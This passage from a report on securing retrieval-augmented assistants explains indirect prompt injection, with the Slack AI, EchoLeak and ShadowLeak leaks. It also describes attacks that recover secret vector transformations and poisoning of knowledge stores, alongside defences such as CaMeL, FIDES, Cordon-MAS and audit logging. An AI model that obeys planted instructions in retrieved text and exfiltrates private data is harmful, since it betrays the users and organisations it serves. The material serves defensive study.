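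Encryption adds 15 milliseconds to the 80 needed to embed 128 queries. A further layer of noise on each question makes it harder for the provider to recognise repeated questions, but it adds more overhead because the office has to fetch extra passages to be sure of receiving the best ones. The table shows how many passages it must fetch to get the ten best among 100,000.

| Noise radius | Vectors of 768 numbers | Vectors of 1,536 numbers |
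|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 108 passages | 245 passages |
| 0.033 | 571 passages | 1,492 passages |

Homomorphic encryption hides more, because it lets a server calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. *PRAG* (2026) uses it to search 100,000 items. One version works entirely on the server and takes just under 1.3 seconds on average to find the ten best matches. Another is more accurate but needs the user's computer to do some of the work and takes about 7.9 seconds.

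Even with encryption, a provider that watches which path the search takes through an index may learn which documents are neighbours. Liu and colleagues report that an observer could recover 18.3 percent of the links in the index, and 6.8 percent when the path was hidden. Hiding the path also made the search find fewer of the right passages. These methods do not affect what the assistant reveals in its answers, because the model receives the decrypted text.

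### A separate vector space for each group

Geometric access control builds permissions into the vectors. A trusted server gives each group of users its own secret transformation, such as a rotation, and applies it to the vectors of the group's documents and questions before they reach the database. The same rotation preserves the angle between a question and a passage, so a search by an officer still finds officers' notes. Two independent random rotations usually leave a question and a passage almost at right angles, so a search by a taxpayer ranks those notes low.

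Another method adds extra numbers, called an anchor, to each vector. Anchors of different groups are at right angles to each other and have length M. For a question and a passage of length 1 before the addition, the similarities become

$$\mathrm{sim}_{\text{same group}}=\frac{e_q\cdot e+M^2}{1+M^2},\qquad \mathrm{sim}_{\text{other group}}\le\frac{1}{1+M^2}.$$

Since e_q · e is at least −1, every passage from the user's own group ranks above every passage from another group if M² is greater than 2.

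Nouyep and colleagues tested the separation on 3,600 medical documents divided among nine groups. Without access control, every query returned at least one forbidden passage, and about 86 percent of the returned passages were forbidden. With the transformations, the search returned no forbidden passages and found the right documents as often as a search that removed forbidden passages beforehand.

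Passing this test doesn't make the vectors secret. Suppose a taxpayer obtains some original vectors from the officers' group and their transformed versions. If the transformation is a rotation or another linear map A, each original vector e and its transformed version v satisfy v = Ae, so she can estimate A by least squares. She can then undo the transformation for the rest of the group and try to reconstruct text from the recovered vectors. She can also transform her own question and search the officers' notes, provided she can send it to the database without going through the trusted server.

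The table shows how many pairs Nouyep and colleagues needed for the estimated transformation to reproduce at least 80 percent of the correct top ten. The ranges cover three embedding models.

| Method | Pairs to recover vectors | Pairs to forge a question | Match between clusters and groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trans-RAG (secret transformation per group) | 300–400 | 500–1,800 | 1.00 |
| Shared rotation with group anchors | 200–300 | 200–300 | 1.00 |
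| Distance-preserving encryption | 300–400 | 500–1,200 | 0.97–1.00 |
| Trans-RAG and anchors combined | 200–400 | 500–1,800 | 1.00 |

A few hundred pairs are enough because embeddings vary more in some directions than in others. For the model with 384 numbers per vector, 159 directions account for 90 percent of the variation. Longer vectors increase the number of pairs needed to forge a question with a secret transformation, but hardly increase the number needed to recover the original vectors. If the groups share a rotation, the attacker can learn almost everything from her own group and needs only one pair from the officers' group to recover its anchor.

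The attacker would struggle to get hundreds of pairs from a group she doesn't belong to. Nouyep and colleagues assume she works with the cloud provider, and present the test as measuring how much protection remains once she has the pairs.

The last column measures what the provider can learn without such help. The provider sorts the stored vectors into clusters with K-means, and the score measures how well the clusters match the true groups, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is what chance would give. Unprotected vectors scored about 0.001, so it is the transformations that separate the groups and reveal which documents belong together. The provider wouldn't learn that one cluster belongs to the auditors, but it could see how many notes the cluster contains and when the office adds more.

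Nouyep and colleagues suggest that the trusted server authenticate every question before it reaches the database, and that the owner change the transformations regularly so that old pairs are no longer useful. Neither measure would stop the provider from clustering the vectors.

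## Isolating the store from the model

Encryption and permission checks stop protecting a passage once it enters the model's prompt. Isolation limits what can happen after that. Retrieved text should inform the answer without being able to control the model's actions, and the model should be unable to change the store or send its contents to outsiders.

Isolation is meant to limit the harm from planted passages that get past the filters. Read permissions determine which passages the assistant may retrieve for a user, while isolation limits what the assistant can do once it has retrieved them. For example, an auditor may read the criteria for selecting audits, so the permission check allows those criteria into her prompt. Isolation must still prevent a planted passage in the same prompt from making the assistant send the criteria to a stranger.

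Least privilege provides part of this isolation, because an assistant without write access can't alter a note even if retrieved text contains instructions to do so. But an assistant that sends letters or saves memories needs more than a read-only account.

### Is retrieved text "only data"?

A language model may treat a retrieved passage as instructions rather than data, even though the office's own instructions tell it what to do. With many ordinary databases, a program can send a command separately from the values it uses, so the database never executes a value as a command. A language model has no such separate channel. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) explains that the program turns the whole conversation into a single string of text. Markers show where each part begins, and training teaches models to treat the parts differently, but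 nothing guarantees that they will.

The model's internal arithmetic mixes the parts too. At each position t in the text, an attention step computes a weighted average of values v_j from the positions up to that point:

$$h_t=\sum_{j\le t}\alpha_{t,j}\,v_j,\qquad \alpha_{t,j}>0,\qquad \sum_{j\le t}\alpha_{t,j}=1$$

An instruction to ignore suspicious passages can make their weights α very small, but not zero. *Cordon-MAS* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) concludes from an informal argument that a model can't inspect a passage without being influenced by it. The argument shows that no instruction can guarantee safety, but not that attacks will succeed, because a tiny influence may not change any word of the answer.

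Removing everything that looks like an instruction doesn't solve the problem. In *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines*, Rai (2026) points out that an order to delete earlier output is normal in a disk utility's manual and suspicious in a news article. Rai trained a small model to judge passages together with the user's question. In tests that paired a harmless and a malicious context for the same sentence, the model judged both correctly for 75 percent of the pairs, compared with 17.5 percent for a keyword filter. The model caught 99.4 percent of the attacks in Rai's main test set, but almost none of PoisonedRAG's texts, which contain no instructions.

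Indirect prompt injection does more damage when the model has tools. In a simple question-answering system, an injected instruction can only affect the answer. An agent's software also carries out tool requests in the model's output, adds the results to the conversation and runs the model again. A sentence in a forum post can therefore make the agent send an email with an officer's rights. Rai cites a survey of 1.2 billion web addresses that found about 15,300 injected instructions on 11,700 pages, roughly 70 percent of them in parts of the page that visitors don't see. That is a tiny share of the web, but an ingestion program may collect the hidden parts along with the rest.

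Schneider, a security consultant, writes in *RAG security* (2026) that developers often make the mistake of screening users' questions for attacks but trusting the retrieved passages, although both enter the same prompt.

### Slack AI, August 2024

Slack AI, the assistant in the workplace messaging service Slack, answers questions using the messages and documents that the user may read. In August 2024, the security company PromptArmor disclosed a way to make it leak private messages. Willison (2024) explains the company's example in *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via indirect prompt injection*. A user has access to a secret key in a private channel. The attacker can't read that channel but posts instructions in a public one. When the user asks Slack AI about the key, the search retrieves both messages, and the answer includes a link with the key in its address. If the user clicks the link,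 the key goes to the attacker's server.

The permission checks worked correctly, since the victim was entitled to read both messages. But there was no boundary between one member's message and the assistant's answer to another member. The public message could determine a link in the answer, and nothing kept private text out of the link's address. This put at risk private messages that the victim could read but the attacker could not.

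Slack (2024) described the circumstances as "very limited and specific", because the attacker needed an account in the same workspace and had to trick a user. It deployed a patch on 20 August, the day of the disclosure, and reported no evidence of unauthorized access to customer data. Slack said what the patch prevents but not how it works. According to ITPro's *Hackers could dupe Slack's AI features to expose private channel messages*, the researchers also warned that an uploaded document containing instructions in white text could have the same effect. If a member unknowingly uploaded such a document, the attacker might not need an account.

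### EchoLeak, 2025

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can search an organisation's emails and files. EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a flaw in Copilot that an outsider could exploit by sending an email. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes an attack by researchers at Aim Security in which Copilot retrieved the email, followed its instructions, gathered internal data from elsewhere and encoded it in a request that the attacker could observe. The victim didn't have to click on anything.

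Two boundaries were missing, so text from an outsider could direct what Copilot did with internal documents, and internal text could leave through an automatic request. Any organisational content that Copilot could retrieve was at risk. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it at 7.5. Microsoft fixed the flaw in its hosted service and reported no known exploitation against customers. *EchoLeak* (2025) describes the attack in its subtitle as the first "real-world" exploit of its kind in a production system, meaning that it worked on a real product, not that it had known victims.

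Microsoft had already fixed a similar flaw in Copilot in July 2024, after its discovery that February. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes how an email made the assistant search the user's inbox and hide the results in a clickable link. Amazon dealt with a related problem in its Q assistant by no longer displaying links. In 2025, researchers demonstrated ShadowLeak, in which an email made ChatGPT's Deep Research agent send inbox data to an attacker's web address. The request came from the agent's service, so it might have left no trace on the computers of the victim's employer.

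Blocking links prevents one kind of data leak, but an assistant with several tools can leak data in other ways. An organisation can run the assistant in a sandbox, which restricts the programs and servers it can reach. However, *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if the sandbox permits email, an injected instruction can still make the assistant send sensitive data in a plausible message. To block that message without blocking all email, the system has to track where the contents came from and who may read them.

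### Labels and checks

Information-flow control attaches this information to the data as labels. Suppose an officer asks the tax office's assistant to write to a taxpayer about her expenses claim. The search returns the public note on expenses, the staff-only audit criteria and a forum post. The post contains a hidden instruction to copy any internal rules into the letter.

| Text | Trust | Who may read it |
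|---|---|---|
| Officer's request | Trusted | Everyone |
| Public note on expenses | Trusted | Everyone |
| Audit criteria | Trusted | Staff |
| Forum post | Untrusted | Everyone |
| Letter drafted from all four | Untrusted | Staff |

The last row follows from a rule for combining labels. Let t be 0 for trusted text and 1 for untrusted text, and let S be the set of people who may read it. Then

$$(t_1,S_1)\sqcup(t_2,S_2)=\big(\max(t_1,t_2),\ S_1\cap S_2\big).$$

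One untrusted source makes the result untrusted, and the rule for readers is the same as for summaries of mixed documents. The program applies this rule to everything in the prompt, because it can't tell which passages influenced the model. Before sending the letter to a set of recipients R, it checks that

$$t=0\qquad\text{and}\qquad R\subseteq S.$$

The draft fails both tests. Ordinary software makes this comparison, so persuasive wording in the forum post has no effect on it.

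Each test covers a gap in the other. The readers test alone would still let the forum post trigger a letter, as long as the letter contained nothing secret. If the assistant used only the trust test, it could send the audit criteria to the taxpayer when only trusted text had led it to do so. Costa and colleagues think such a disclosure can be assumed to be intentional, but a model can also misunderstand a request.

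The tests work only if the labels are right. The tax office could derive the labels from signatures, sources and read permissions. But if an attacker signs a false note with the finance ministry's stolen key, the note gets a trusted label.

Simple labelling also makes an agent much less useful. Once the agent has read a forum post, everything it does later in that conversation counts as untrusted, so it can't send even a harmless reminder. The CaMeL and FIDES designs try to avoid this.

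### CaMeL: planning before reading

Google DeepMind introduced CaMeL in 2025. It divides the work between two models so that the one making the plan never sees untrusted text. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe the procedure:

1. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter runs the program. When a step needs information from untrusted text, a quarantined model without tools extracts it.
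3. The interpreter stores the extracted value with its sources and permitted readers.
4. Before each tool call, a policy uses these records to allow or refuse the call.

Suppose an officer asks the assistant to find an adviser's email address in a ticket and send the adviser a form. Instructions hidden in the ticket can't add a step, because the plan already exists, but they can make the quarantined model extract the attacker's address instead. The policy can prevent this by blocking addresses taken from tickets, though that would also block the officer's legitimate request.

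CaMeL's own evaluation used AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. According to *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026), CaMeL completed 77 percent of the tasks, compared with 84 percent for an undefended agent. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but that it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw, a rival system, completed 59. Its developers had to adapt CaMeL's published code to run the comparison, so how much usefulness CaMeL loses remains uncertain.

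That protection depends on the policy checks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which also presents a rival system, reran CaMeL with and without them. Without the checks, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded with the model MiMo-v2.5. With them, every attack failed, but the agent again completed far fewer tasks.

CaMeL checks each action only when the plan reaches it, so a long plan may fail at its last step. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore add a check of the whole plan before any tool runs. Their checker translates the plan into a finite set of states and tests rules about the order of events, such as that no letter may go out before an officer approves it. If a plan can break a rule, the checker reports how to the privileged model, which can then repair the plan. Because the check allows for any number of loop repetitions, it may reject some safe plans.

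### FIDES: hiding text behind names

FIDES, developed by Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, doesn't require a complete plan in advance. When a tool returns untrusted text, the planning model receives only a name for it, such as "post 1", which it can pass to other tools without reading the text. If an officer wants a summary of three forum posts sent to a colleague, a quarantined model writes the summary, which also gets a name, and the planning model sends it without reading it. A planted post may distort the summary or leave it empty, but it can't change the recipient.

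Some tasks depend on the hidden text. For example, an officer may want the assistant to open a repair ticket if a forum post reports a broken form. The system can limit the quarantined model to answering yes or no. The attacker can still cause an unnecessary ticket by forcing a "yes", but a one-bit answer can't carry a new instruction. FIDES includes the type of answer in the label, so a policy can accept a yes or no from an untrusted source and refuse free text.

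Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks with GPT-4o. The table compares it with an ordinary agent. The percentages are the share of tasks completed without an attack, and the injection counts leave out cases the researchers judged not to be real successes.

| Design | Successful injections | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
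| Ordinary agent, with checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, no checks | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES, with checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Across the four environments, the agent completed an average of 84 percent of tasks without protection, 42 percent with simple labelling and 50 percent with FIDES. Hiding text behind names thus recovered only a small part of the loss. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, the agent completed 68 percent of the travel tasks under FIDES instead of 41 percent. The paper's summary also gives a loss of only 6.3 percent, but that figure is for o1 with the policy checks switched off, and FIDES doesn't provide its guarantee without them.

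The test gave FIDES accurate labels. Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, but an office can't know in advance where attacks will appear. The guarantee also covers only direct copying of secrets. If the assistant publishes a repair notice only when a confidential report mentions a fault, anyone who reads the notice can infer that the report mentions one.

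Hiding text can also greatly increase token use. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted CaMeL and FIDES to computer-use agents. The CaMeL version added 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended agent used, and the FIDES version added 29.6 times as many because it sent the full history to the planner again at every step.

Neither design can help much when the user asks the agent to obey a document. If an officer tells the assistant to do whatever a ticket asks, the labels show that the ticket is untrusted, but not which of its requests the officer would have approved. According to *The LLMbda Calculus*, one of the two successful injections in CaMeL's own evaluation was of this kind, in a task that required following a document to make a payment. The other occurred in a travel task where the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and AgentDojo's text matching counted the quotation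 as a success for the attacker. The paper finds cases from this small group in the results of four independently developed systems, including CaMeL and FIDES, and interprets them as a limit of information-flow control in general.

### False facts that trigger no action

The assistant can answer the sole trader's question about her filing deadline without sending or changing anything, so if a planted passage gives 31 March, the harm comes from the answer itself. By default, FIDES treats a reply to the user as harmless and doesn't check it. Its count of zero successful injections also excludes attacks that altered text without redirecting the agent or leaking secrets, which is all an ordinary poisoned answer does. The office could apply the trust test to answers too, but then the assistant could no longer use the forum.

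Cordon-MAS, by Yu and colleagues, is meant to protect the answer. Its rule is that the model writing the answer may never read untrusted natural-language text. Four components share the work:

1. The Extractor reads the retrieved passages and turns them into claim cards, such as "online return – has deadline – 31 March", each with its source.
2. The Auditor compares the cards and rejects suspicious ones.
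3. The Gate decides whether the remaining cards are enough to answer the question.
4. The Synthesizer writes the answer from those cards alone.

RobustRAG also has the model read passages separately, but there each reading produces an answer directly from the original text. Cordon-MAS removes the persuasive wording first. A story about why the January deadline has lapsed would shrink to a bare date. The date is still false, however, so the Auditor has to catch it. It gives each claim c a risk score:

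$$R(c)=I(c)\,\big(1-S(c)\big)$$

S is the share of claims from other documents on the same subject that agree with c, and I measures how much the answer would change without c. The Auditor rejects claims with a score above 0.65 and certifies those at 0.45 or below.

Suppose two notes give 31 January and one planted post gives 31 March. No other claim supports the planted date, so S is 0. If I is 0.9, the score is 0.9 and the Auditor rejects the planted claim. The attacker then adds two more posts with the same date. Each planted claim now agrees with two of the other four, so S rises to 0.5 and the score falls to 0.45, which is low enough for certification. A true claim found in only one note, such as the tax office's single note on a new relief, can score as high as a lone planted post. Cordon-MAS therefore depends on agreement between sources, much as voting does.

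### How strong is the evidence for Cordon-MAS?

Yu and colleagues tested Cordon-MAS against Confundo's planted texts on five question sets, using about 50 questions from each. A language model judged whether each answer endorsed the false claim. The average attack success rate was 27.5 percent without a defence, 14.3 percent with RobustRAG and 2.1 percent (5 of 241 answers) with Cordon-MAS.

The defence was much less effective in a larger test. On about 100 questions from SciFact, a set of scientific claims, the attack succeeded in 65.3 percent of cases without a defence and 46.9 percent with the original Auditor. An improved Auditor, which also checks whether a claim is plausible given what the model learned in training, lowered this to 26.5 percent. The smaller test had given 2.0 percent on SciFact. Yu and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the larger test's sample of questions,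 which had more planted documents that agreed with one another, and consider that test more reliable. On Natural Questions, the larger test gave 4.0 percent with Cordon-MAS and 8.1 percent without, a difference that could be due to chance.

CorruptRAG texts produced a similar result. With five of them planted per question, the improved system lowered the attack's success rate on SciFact from 62 to 26 percent. In a separate test of planted documents written to support one another, 70.3 percent of the false claims passed the Auditor. Like TrustRAG's second stage, the plausibility check is weak on facts newer than the model's training data, such as this year's allowance.

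The experiments suggest that most of the protection comes from the Auditor, although the paper presents these results as evidence for isolation. When Yu and colleagues removed the Auditor but still withheld the original passages from the Synthesizer, the attack succeeded 41 percent of the time on average, compared with 27.5 percent for the undefended system. Isolation alone therefore didn't protect the answering model from false facts, and turning a planted passage into a neat claim card may even make it more convincing.

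The isolation is also less strict than the rule suggests. The claim cards contain short text that the Extractor copies word for word where possible, so some of the attacker's wording can still reach the Synthesizer. FIDES would treat such free text as untrusted.

Several details make the exact figures doubtful. Yu and colleagues say they planted one document per question in their main test, but their counts show 238 planted documents retrieved for 50 SciFact questions, almost five each. For the undefended system on SciFact, with the same model and random seed, different tables give success rates of 62, 54 and 43 percent. The Extractor produced claims from only 28 percent of the planted documents retrieved. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the rest may be extraction failures, so a better Extractor could let more attacks through.

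Cordon-MAS also refuses many legitimate questions. It answered 60 percent of questions when nobody was attacking, and only 40 percent on HotpotQA, where the Extractor breaks up chains of facts by processing each document separately. Its answers were usually right. The table combines the two rates into the share of all questions answered correctly, for the three question sets on which Yu and colleagues measured both.

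| Question set | Undefended system | Cordon-MAS |
|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 46% | 64% |
| Natural Questions | 66% | 39% |
| MS-MARCO | 67% | 64% |

The tax office might accept more refusals on questions about penalties, where a wrong answer is costly, and refer those taxpayers to an officer. For routine questions, the loss on Natural Questions would be hard to justify. Each answer also takes 2.2 times as long and costs 2.8 times as much as one from an undefended system.

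## Audit logs, tracing poison to its source, and recovery

Some planted passages will get past all these defences, so the tax office also needs a way to find out what went wrong and repair the damage. An audit examines records to establish who did what and whether they were allowed to. Those records come from an audit log, which software writes as events happen.

An audit log records what people and programs did with a document, including which clerk changed it, which questions retrieved it and who received the answers. A provenance record describes the document's history. The office needs both because it can use the provenance record to trace a false date to its source, and the audit log to find the taxpayers who read that date.

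### What a log must hold

Suppose the sole trader asks in November when she must file online. The assistant answers 31 March, she files in February, and a penalty notice arrives in March. When she complains, the office has to reconstruct an answer from four months earlier.

| Log entry | Example | Why the office needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Question and time | "When must I file online?", 12 November, 10:42 | The same question may retrieve other passages on another day |
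| User and permissions | Taxpayer account, public notes only | To contact her and check what she was entitled to read |
| Passages and their versions | Passage 48213, version 2, and four others | Someone may have changed the text since |
| Ranks and scores | Passage 48213 came first, with 0.91 | To see what the passage displaced |
| Versions of the index and embedding model | Index of 11 November | To repeat the search |
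| Language model and instructions | Model version and standing instructions | Another model may have handled the same passages differently |
| Answer | "31 March" | To establish what she was told |

The log also needs each passage's version number, which is easy to overlook. If a clerk corrected passage 48213 in December, its identifier now leads to the corrected text, which gives 31 January, and the office might wrongly blame the language model for an earlier answer based on the old text. The log can hold a hash of each passage instead of its text, as long as the office keeps the old versions elsewhere. If the assistant reuses a stored answer, the log also needs an entry for each person who receives it.

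Asking the question again is a poor substitute for a log, because the index has changed since November and many language models choose their words partly at random.

### How RAGForensics traces a wrong answer

The log shows which five passages the model read, but not which of them caused the error. RAGForensics, the system that Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, describe as the first of its kind, tries to identify the responsible passages. It starts from a question and a wrong answer that a user has reported:

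1. It repeats the search and collects the top-k passages.
2. It shows a language model one passage at a time, with the question and the reported answer. The model judges whether the passage tries to induce that answer, ignoring whether the answer is true.
3. It sets aside the passages that the model flags and searches again without them.
4. It stops when it has found k passages that the model considers harmless.

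If an attacker planted five passages with the date 31 March and k is 5, the first search returns only planted passages. The second returns the office's own notes, and the process ends after ten judgements without examining the other passages in the store.

Zhang and colleagues tested RAGForensics on Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO against two versions of PoisonedRAG and an attack that plants instructions, using GPT-4o-mini to make the judgements. For each combination of dataset and attack, they used 50 questions that the system had answered as the attacker wanted. RAGForensics classified 97.4 to 99.6 percent of the passages correctly. It missed at most 3.2 percent of the planted passages and wrongly flagged at most 2.7 percent of the harmless ones. Accuracy stayed about the same when the attacker planted up to 40 passages per question.

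A simpler method is to prompt the answering model to identify which passages it used. This was 83 to 91 percent accurate against PoisonedRAG and at least 99 percent accurate against planted instructions, where it did slightly better than RAGForensics on two of the three question sets.

The researchers also tested attackers who knew the method. These attackers wrote in some planted texts that the text would lead the model to the correct answer, and disguised others by including the correct answer. Accuracy stayed between 96.4 and 100 percent.

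All these results depend on someone reporting the error. The researchers simulated the reports by selecting attacks that had succeeded, so every report was justified and contained the attacker's answer. In practice, RAGForensics won't trace poison that nobody notices. The sole trader, for example, has no reason to complain in November, because 31 March looks like a normal answer.

Reports can also be wrong or malicious. The judging model does not check whether an answer is true, so someone who reports "31 January" as an error could get the office's correct notes flagged. Zhang and colleagues did not test false reports. A clerk should confirm the error and check the flagged passages before anyone deletes them. At the highest measured error rate, judging five harmless passages per report would produce about one false alarm in every seven reports.

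A flagged passage may also be an honest error, such as a mistyped month. If the answer stays the same after the office removes all the flagged passages, Zhang and colleagues conclude that the error came from the language model. That conclusion could be wrong when a false claim is spread over several documents that each look harmless, as in *Micro-Collaborative Poisoning*. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't trace attacks that aim for any wrong answer instead of a particular one.

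The log makes tracing more reliable because the office can examine the passages the model read in November. A search in March would miss any text the attacker had since removed.

### Recovery

Once the office has found the passage, it saves a copy as evidence and then withdraws the passage from search. The false date may also be in partitions for different roles, stored answers, summaries, graph descriptions that the ingestion program derived from the passage, and an assistant's memory. The office can check its work by asking the reported question again in several wordings.

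The second step is to close the route the passage came through. If it came from a forum, the office suspends the forum as a source and reviews everything the same member posted. If it carried the ministry's signature, the ministry has to revoke the key, and the office has to review what that key signed. The write log helps with these reviews because it lists every passage that entered through the same account, source or key.

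Next, the office restores the knowledge base. It can delete the bad passages, which works if it has found them all. If it isn't sure, it can return to a copy of the index from before the attack, but it loses the legitimate changes made since. An office that changes 300 notes a month and discovers the attack after four months would have to check and reapply about 1,200 changes. The office can also rebuild the index from source documents it trusts, which is slower but also removes derived text and altered vectors.

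Devices that use signed knowledge packs refuse older versions, so to undo a false date in version 42, the ministry has to publish the content of version 41 again as version 43.

The last step is to find the people who received the false date. The office searches the log for every answer whose prompt contained the passage, then reads those answers, because the model won't have repeated the date in all of them. It can write to taxpayers with accounts, but it can reach anonymous users only through a public correction. This step is the most urgent if the deadline has not passed, so the office should start as soon as it identifies the passage, without waiting for the rebuild.

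### Ghost vectors

Some databases only mark a vector as deleted and leave it on the disk. *Ghost Vectors* (Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues, 2026) studies the data that remains after such deletions.

This matters when the office deletes a taxpayer's letter, or a staff-only note that it indexed by mistake. Someone who can read the index files, for example from a backup, could extract the vector and reconstruct part of the text by embedding inversion. The risk matters little for a planted passage because the attacker already knows its text.

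The researchers stored 5,000 Wikipedia texts in each of three systems and deleted 500. In ChromaDB, they recovered all 500 deleted vectors from the index file, almost unchanged. The FAISS index they used has no delete function, so every vector stayed. They could not read Weaviate's file format, but its files grew from 52.5 to 55.4 megabytes after the deletion, which suggests but doesn't prove that the vectors were still there.

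They then ran Vec2Text on the deleted vectors and compared the output with the original text using ROUGE-L, a measure of shared wording. As a defence, they encrypted the deleted vectors and discarded the key.

| Deleted texts | Score after ordinary deletion | Score after encryption |
|---|---|---|
| 500 Wikipedia texts | 0.207 | 0.000 |
| 1,000 invented clinical records | 0.085 | 0.000 |
| 1,000 simulated patient histories | 0.290 | 0.000 |
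| 100 real intensive-care notes | 0.005–0.009 | not reported |

The attack had recovered less text than the drop from 0.207 to zero suggests. Vec2Text still scored about 0.073 when the researchers added enough noise to the vectors to erase all trace of the original, because it writes fluent sentences that share common words with almost any text. So roughly a third of the 0.207 may be chance overlap. The recovered names are better evidence of harm. The attack recovered 25.5 percent of the personal names and 46.4 percent of the places from 98 biographies of living people.

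The attack failed on the real clinical notes even without a defence. Liu and colleagues point out that a low score in such a case reflects a weak attacker rather than a strong defence. Further training on medical text and a better way of choosing words raised the score to 0.232, but only on the records the researchers kept for that comparison. The figures for real notes therefore don't show that deleted medical vectors are safe.

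The proposed defence, epoch key rotation, gives each user a separate key. When a user asks for deletion, the program encrypts that user's vectors, destroys the key and signs a record of the event. This took 2.5 milliseconds for 500 vectors, compared with 2.25 seconds for rebuilding the index. The protection relies on standard encryption, so a better inversion method would not weaken it, but it depends on every copy of the key being destroyed. The researchers found that an ordinary delete command in SQLite, a common database, can leave the key recoverable on the disk, and they recommend special hardware for storing keys. The signed record does not prove that no copy of the key survives.

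Chakraborttii and colleagues also give rebuilding a score of 0.207, as if it offered no protection, but that score is for an attacker who copied the index before the rebuild. A rebuild that leaves out the deleted entries removes them from the new index. The researchers acknowledge that vectors copied before a key rotation also remain readable. Neither method cleans old backups, so the office has to delete those or encrypt them from the start with keys it can destroy later.

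Deleting a document completely can conflict with auditing. If the office erases every version of a taxpayer's letter, it can no longer show which text led to a wrong answer. A hash in the log would still let the office identify the letter if someone produced a copy.

### "It is logged, so someone is accountable"

This argument depends on three assumptions that can each be wrong: that the log is complete, that investigators can use it safely, and that its entries can be traced to a person.

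In July 2025, Zack Korman of the security company Pistachio noticed that Microsoft 365 Copilot sometimes summarised a file without the audit log showing which file it had used. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* reports that a user could cause this by wording an ordinary request in a certain way, and that it could also happen by chance. An employee about to leave for a competitor could have read files through Copilot without the log showing which ones.

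Accounts of the gap differ slightly. Pistachio describes the log as empty, and heise online's *AI assistant* refers to an empty log entry. Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) says the audit events were recorded but lacked details of the files in SharePoint, Microsoft's document storage service. On that account, an investigator could see that someone had used Copilot but not what it had read.

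Microsoft rated the flaw "important" and scheduled a full fix for 17 August. According to Pistachio, Microsoft told Korman that it did not plan to inform customers, and another researcher had disclosed the same problem a year earlier. Pistachio sells security products, but the two other publications support its main point. None of the three gives the number of incomplete entries. Customers who don't know about the gap may still treat their old logs as complete.

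Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building AI agents, had a different gap. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) found that from at least 29 August to 25 September 2025, the tool did not log certain administrative actions, including changes to how agents were shared and how users signed in. Microsoft fixed this by 5 October, but logging for two of the four reported event types later became unreliable again and still was in March 2026. The tax office should therefore test its log regularly by performing known actions and checking that the entries appear.

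An administrator who copies the index file, as in the ghost vector attack, never queries the database, so the database log doesn't record the access. The office needs a separate log for its storage system. It also has to prevent people whose actions are logged from tampering with the logs, for example by sending copies to a system that its clerks can't change.

A complete log is itself a valuable target for attackers. If a taxpayer asks what happens to people who haven't declared cash income for three years, the log then contains something close to a confession, and the answers an auditor receives may quote the staff-only criteria. Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365* warns that an attacker who takes over an administrator's account could collect sensitive data from logs that contain such text.

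The office can keep identifiers, hashes and times in a general log, and store questions and answers in a separate encrypted log that takes two people to open. It can also delete the questions and answers after a fixed period, but a 30-day limit would have erased the sole trader's answer long before her penalty notice arrived. The period has to last until users are likely to have discovered an error, which may take many months for a tax deadline.

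Finally, an entry may include only a program's name. If the assistant reads documents through its own account, the document system records "assistant" no matter which taxpayer or officer made the request. Copilot's normal entries record a file access as a Copilot interaction instead of an access by the user. Korman considers this correct, because the user did not open the file directly, but an investigator who searches only for users' file accesses will miss these entries. Each entry should therefore include both the program and the person it acted for. The write log has the same problem with forum posts, which enter the store under the ingestion program's name.

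An audit log can mislead even when it names the right person. If a planted post makes the assistant add the audit criteria to an officer's letter, the log shows that the officer's account sent them. An investigator can tell only from the list of retrieved passages that she didn't ask for this. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) proposes recording the whole chain from source data through retrieval and decision to the action and its effect, with an entry each time one agent hands work to another. Such a record helps an investigator explain the letter, but the office still has to decide in advance who is responsible for the assistant's sources and permissions.

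### What official texts recommend

The most detailed government text on this subject is advice. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), published in May 2025 with the US agencies CISA and FBI and partners in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends the following:

- Track where data came from and log its path through the AI system, in a signed, append-only record of changes.
- Sign the original data, and have each person who makes a change sign the new version.
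- Generally give an AI system's output the same classification as its input.
- Erase drives securely before reusing or discarding them.

The recommendation on classification applies to logs, because a log entry that quotes the audit criteria needs the same protection as the criteria. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) encourages organisations to review the guidance but creates no legal duty.

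Much of the guidance concerns training data, and not all of it suits a knowledge store. One suggestion is that slow changes in performance indicate natural drift and abrupt ones indicate an attack. But PoisonedRAG affected only the questions it targeted, so an attack on a single tax question could leave overall performance almost unchanged.

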